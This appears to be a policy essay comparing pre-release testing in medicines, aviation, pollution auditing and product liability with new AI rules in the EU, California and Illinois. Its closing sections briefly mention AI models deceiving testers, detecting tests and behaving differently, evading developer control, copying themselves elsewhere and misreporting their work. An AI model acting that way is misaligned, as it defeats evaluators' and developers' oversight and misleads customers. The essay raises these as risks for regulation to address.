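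California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act now require some protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers lobbied against laws containing such protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. The concern is legitimate because an employee who reports a flaw in a model may have to describe how the model works. A confidential channel to a regulator would address most of this concern and let employees report a test result without resigning first.

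## Evidence from industries that must test before sale

American law forbids companies to sell a new medicine or airliner until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. Such rules have existed for decades, long enough for researchers to measure some of their benefits and drawbacks.

### Medicines

In 1937, the drug company S. E. Massengill sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance but not its toxicity, because no law required a toxicity test. More than 100 people died. Government inspectors recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons shipped, so the remaining roughly six gallons caused all the harm. Prosecutors could charge the company only with mislabelling the product as an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and the company was fined about $26,000.

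In 1938, Congress passed a stricter law that required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. They could start selling the drug if the agency didn't object within a set period, usually 60 days. A 1962 law also required well-controlled studies showing that the drug worked, and made companies wait for the FDA's explicit approval.

The 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. But the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law, because a reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of safety. So the case for the 1962 law depends largely on whether it was worth making companies prove that their drugs worked.

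The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 US law requiring companies to prove a new drug works before selling it did consumers more harm than good. Companies introduced about 41 new drugs a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962. Peltzman predicted from the growth of the market that they would introduce about as many each year from 1963 to 1970, but the actual figure was about 16. He found little sign that the law had mainly kept out useless drugs, and concluded that it cost consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines would have.

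Later researchers doubted that the law had caused the whole decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness in the 1960s. They found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen threefold without the law, as Britain's did, then the law halved it, which is a large effect but much smaller than the full American decline. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has shown that the FDA was already asking for evidence of effectiveness before 1962, which makes comparisons of the years before and after the law less reliable.

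Peltzman probably underestimated the benefits as well. Between 1938 and 1962, the FDA allowed drugs onto the market on safety evidence alone. It later had experts review them, and eventually judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Patients taking those products had paid for nothing and may have gone without a better treatment.

A 1992 law made FDA drug reviews faster. Companies paid fees so that the agency could hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe had led to the loss of at most about 56,000. Much of the earlier delay came from waiting for a reviewer, which produced no new evidence about the drug.

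The deadlines did some harm, though. In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA approved many drugs just before a deadline, and that these drugs had more safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. This is some of the best evidence from any industry that a fixed date can make checks worse, even when the people checking aren't selling the product.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

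Boeing had to convince a regulator that its aircraft was safe, and had a great deal to lose if it was not. In 2011, American Airlines, a loyal customer, told Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus, including a new, more fuel-efficient model. Boeing gave up the idea of designing a new aircraft and put larger engines on its existing 737. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically, based on a single sensor's reading.

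Airlines wanted to avoid the cost of retraining their pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required training in a simulator. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the software. As a result, pilots' manuals did not mention the software. A jury later acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged.

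The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. A 2020 investigation by a committee of the US House of Representatives found that 39% of those who answered an internal survey in 2016 had perceived undue pressure. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

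A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

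This cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, but the risk of such a loss did not make the company careful beforehand. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so simulator training would have cost Boeing $150 million in discounts on that order alone. A manager who put the chance of a $20 billion disaster below 0.75% would have expected avoiding the training to save Boeing money. Even if nobody at Boeing made this calculation, it shows how a huge possible loss can fail to deter an overconfident company. The employees who made the decisions would also have paid very little of the $20 billion themselves.

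Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite aviation as an industry that requires independent certification instead of taking manufacturers at their word. The Boeing 737 MAX's certification was much less independent than it appeared. Still, the system as a whole has worked well. American airlines went almost 16 years, from 2009 to 2025, without a major fatal crash.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

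A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat offers unusually strong evidence on who should choose and pay auditors. The state required many factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so the auditors had the same conflict of interest as evaluators hired by AI developers.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports the trial, which covered 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and more accurate auditors earned more in the second year.

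Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. A clean report was therefore almost no evidence that a factory met the limit. Even if every factory that auditors reported as over the limit really was, so were about 56% of those that passed.

The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over a limit. At that rate, only about 20% of the factories that passed on particulates would have been over the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. Better information changed behaviour here partly because Gujarat's regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure.

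The trial doesn't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. That makes it hard to predict what would happen if a government copied only one of them for AI. The repeat measurements may be the hardest to copy. Engineers can check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, but there is no similarly reliable measure of a model's alignment for checking an evaluator's work.

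### Lawsuits over medical implants

Courts can punish a company for a harmful product even if no regulator had to approve its tests. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, examines a sudden rise in liability risk. Vitek's jaw implants, which contained Teflon, broke apart in many patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont won most of the cases but spent far more on its defence than it had earned from selling Teflon for implants. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

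Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. The suppliers responded to the risk by leaving the market, so implant makers that had done nothing wrong lost their source of materials. But the study did not measure patient safety, and some implants that nobody developed might have been dangerous.

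More moderate liability may instead encourage research. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that manufacturers' research spending tended to rise with their industry's liability costs, then fall once those costs became very high. They suggest that companies design safer products when the liability risk is manageable.

Like DuPont, AI developers supply something that other companies build into products. If a developer had to pay for all the harm those products caused, it might refuse to serve hospitals rather than test its model more thoroughly. However, DuPont sold an ordinary plastic that Vitek misused, whereas AI developers shape how their models behave and are often the only ones who can correct a fault.

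### What AI developers must now do

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring tests of AI models. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, X has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

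A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to run state-of-the-art evaluations before it puts a model on the European market. The risks it must always assess include loss of control, and the code lists misalignment as a possible cause. Its testers must try to minimise the chance that the model deceives them. The company must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it cannot find qualified ones or the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

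Under the EU's code, a company may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but it sets the criteria itself. It must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies those criteria, explains how it decided to release the model, and includes its test results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. These reports could give officials the evidence about release decisions that the public mostly lacks. But the company does not have to wait for the office's approval, so the code gives the regulator less power over a release than the 1938 drug law did.

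The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act against model developers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and order changes, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In serious cases, it can restrict a model's availability in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about outside evaluations. The office's evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

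The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of any outside involvement in those assessments. The law does not prescribe a particular test, set a passing mark or require an audit.

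This law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This includes risk from a model that evades its developer's control. A model that only exaggerates its work falls outside the definition, even if it misleads many customers.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, copies most of this and adds a yearly independent audit. According to an earlier official version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, but does not have to test the model. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker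 signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection has some force when a framework is vague, but developers can fix this by writing clearer ones.

| | EU code and AI Act | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Required, by state-of-the-art methods | Only those in the developer's own framework | Only those in the developer's own framework |
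| Outside check | Evaluation of the model, with exceptions | None required | Yearly audit of compliance |
| Enforcer | EU AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of €600 million. California's maximum fine is less than 18 hours' revenue for even the smallest company that has to publish a framework. It is also about what a week's delay might cost a leading developer, according to the earlier rough estimate from training costs. A developer that expected California's maximum fine might still save money by breaking its framework to release a week earlier, although the bad publicity could cost it much more.

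Both states can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. The threat of a fine makes developers' promises more credible, but also gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues had already found many frameworks too vague to check.

Under the Illinois bill, a developer chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest influence, but an auditor may still be lenient to win next year's contract. Connecticut is trying another system, where the state may approve up to five organisations to verify developers' safety. LawAI reports that their certificates would help a developer in court without fully protecting it. Developers would typically choose and pay these organisations too.

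### Where the comparison fails

When Congress required controlled studies of new drugs in 1962, researchers already knew how to run them. They could give a drug to one group of patients and not to another, and compare how many in each group recovered. Nobody has an equivalent test for alignment. A law can require developers to use the best tests available, as the European code does, but a model that passes them may still be misaligned. Regulators may also find it hard to prove that a developer chose weak tests.

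AI products also change much faster. A new drug often takes a decade to develop and can stay on sale for many more, and the MAX took almost six years from launch to its first passengers. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's best public model for 75 days. The European code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. If OpenAI began them only once the model was finished, they would take up more than a third of such a period. A month of extra tests takes up a much smaller part of a drug's life. Fast replacement also makes it harder to learn from mistakes, because developers may withdraw a model before anyone has studied its long-term effects.

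Unlike drugs, cars can be designed to perform better when they are being tested. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and reduce their pollution only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered this by measuring emissions during driving, and the EU later added road tests to its requirements. Developers can likewise monitor AI models in real use. However, Volkswagen's engineers had written the deceptive software, so investigators could find it and question the people responsible, whereas a model might learn to detect tests without anybody intending it.

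Most drugs and aircraft stop harming more people once regulators remove them from use. Inspectors could collect the poisonous elixir bottle by bottle, and airlines could ground the MAX within days. The European code likewise calls for developers to withdraw or recall a model if necessary. They can do this if the model runs only on their own computers, but not if thousands of people have downloaded it or if it has copied itself elsewhere. The code also lists hard-to-reverse or irreversible harm among the features that can make a risk systemic.

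For ordinary misalignment, such as a model that misreports its work, a developer can usually withdraw the model, and the comparison with medicines is closer. Drug regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval because trials miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. Such monitoring is less common for AI, even in medicine. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of the AI-based medical tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring them in use.
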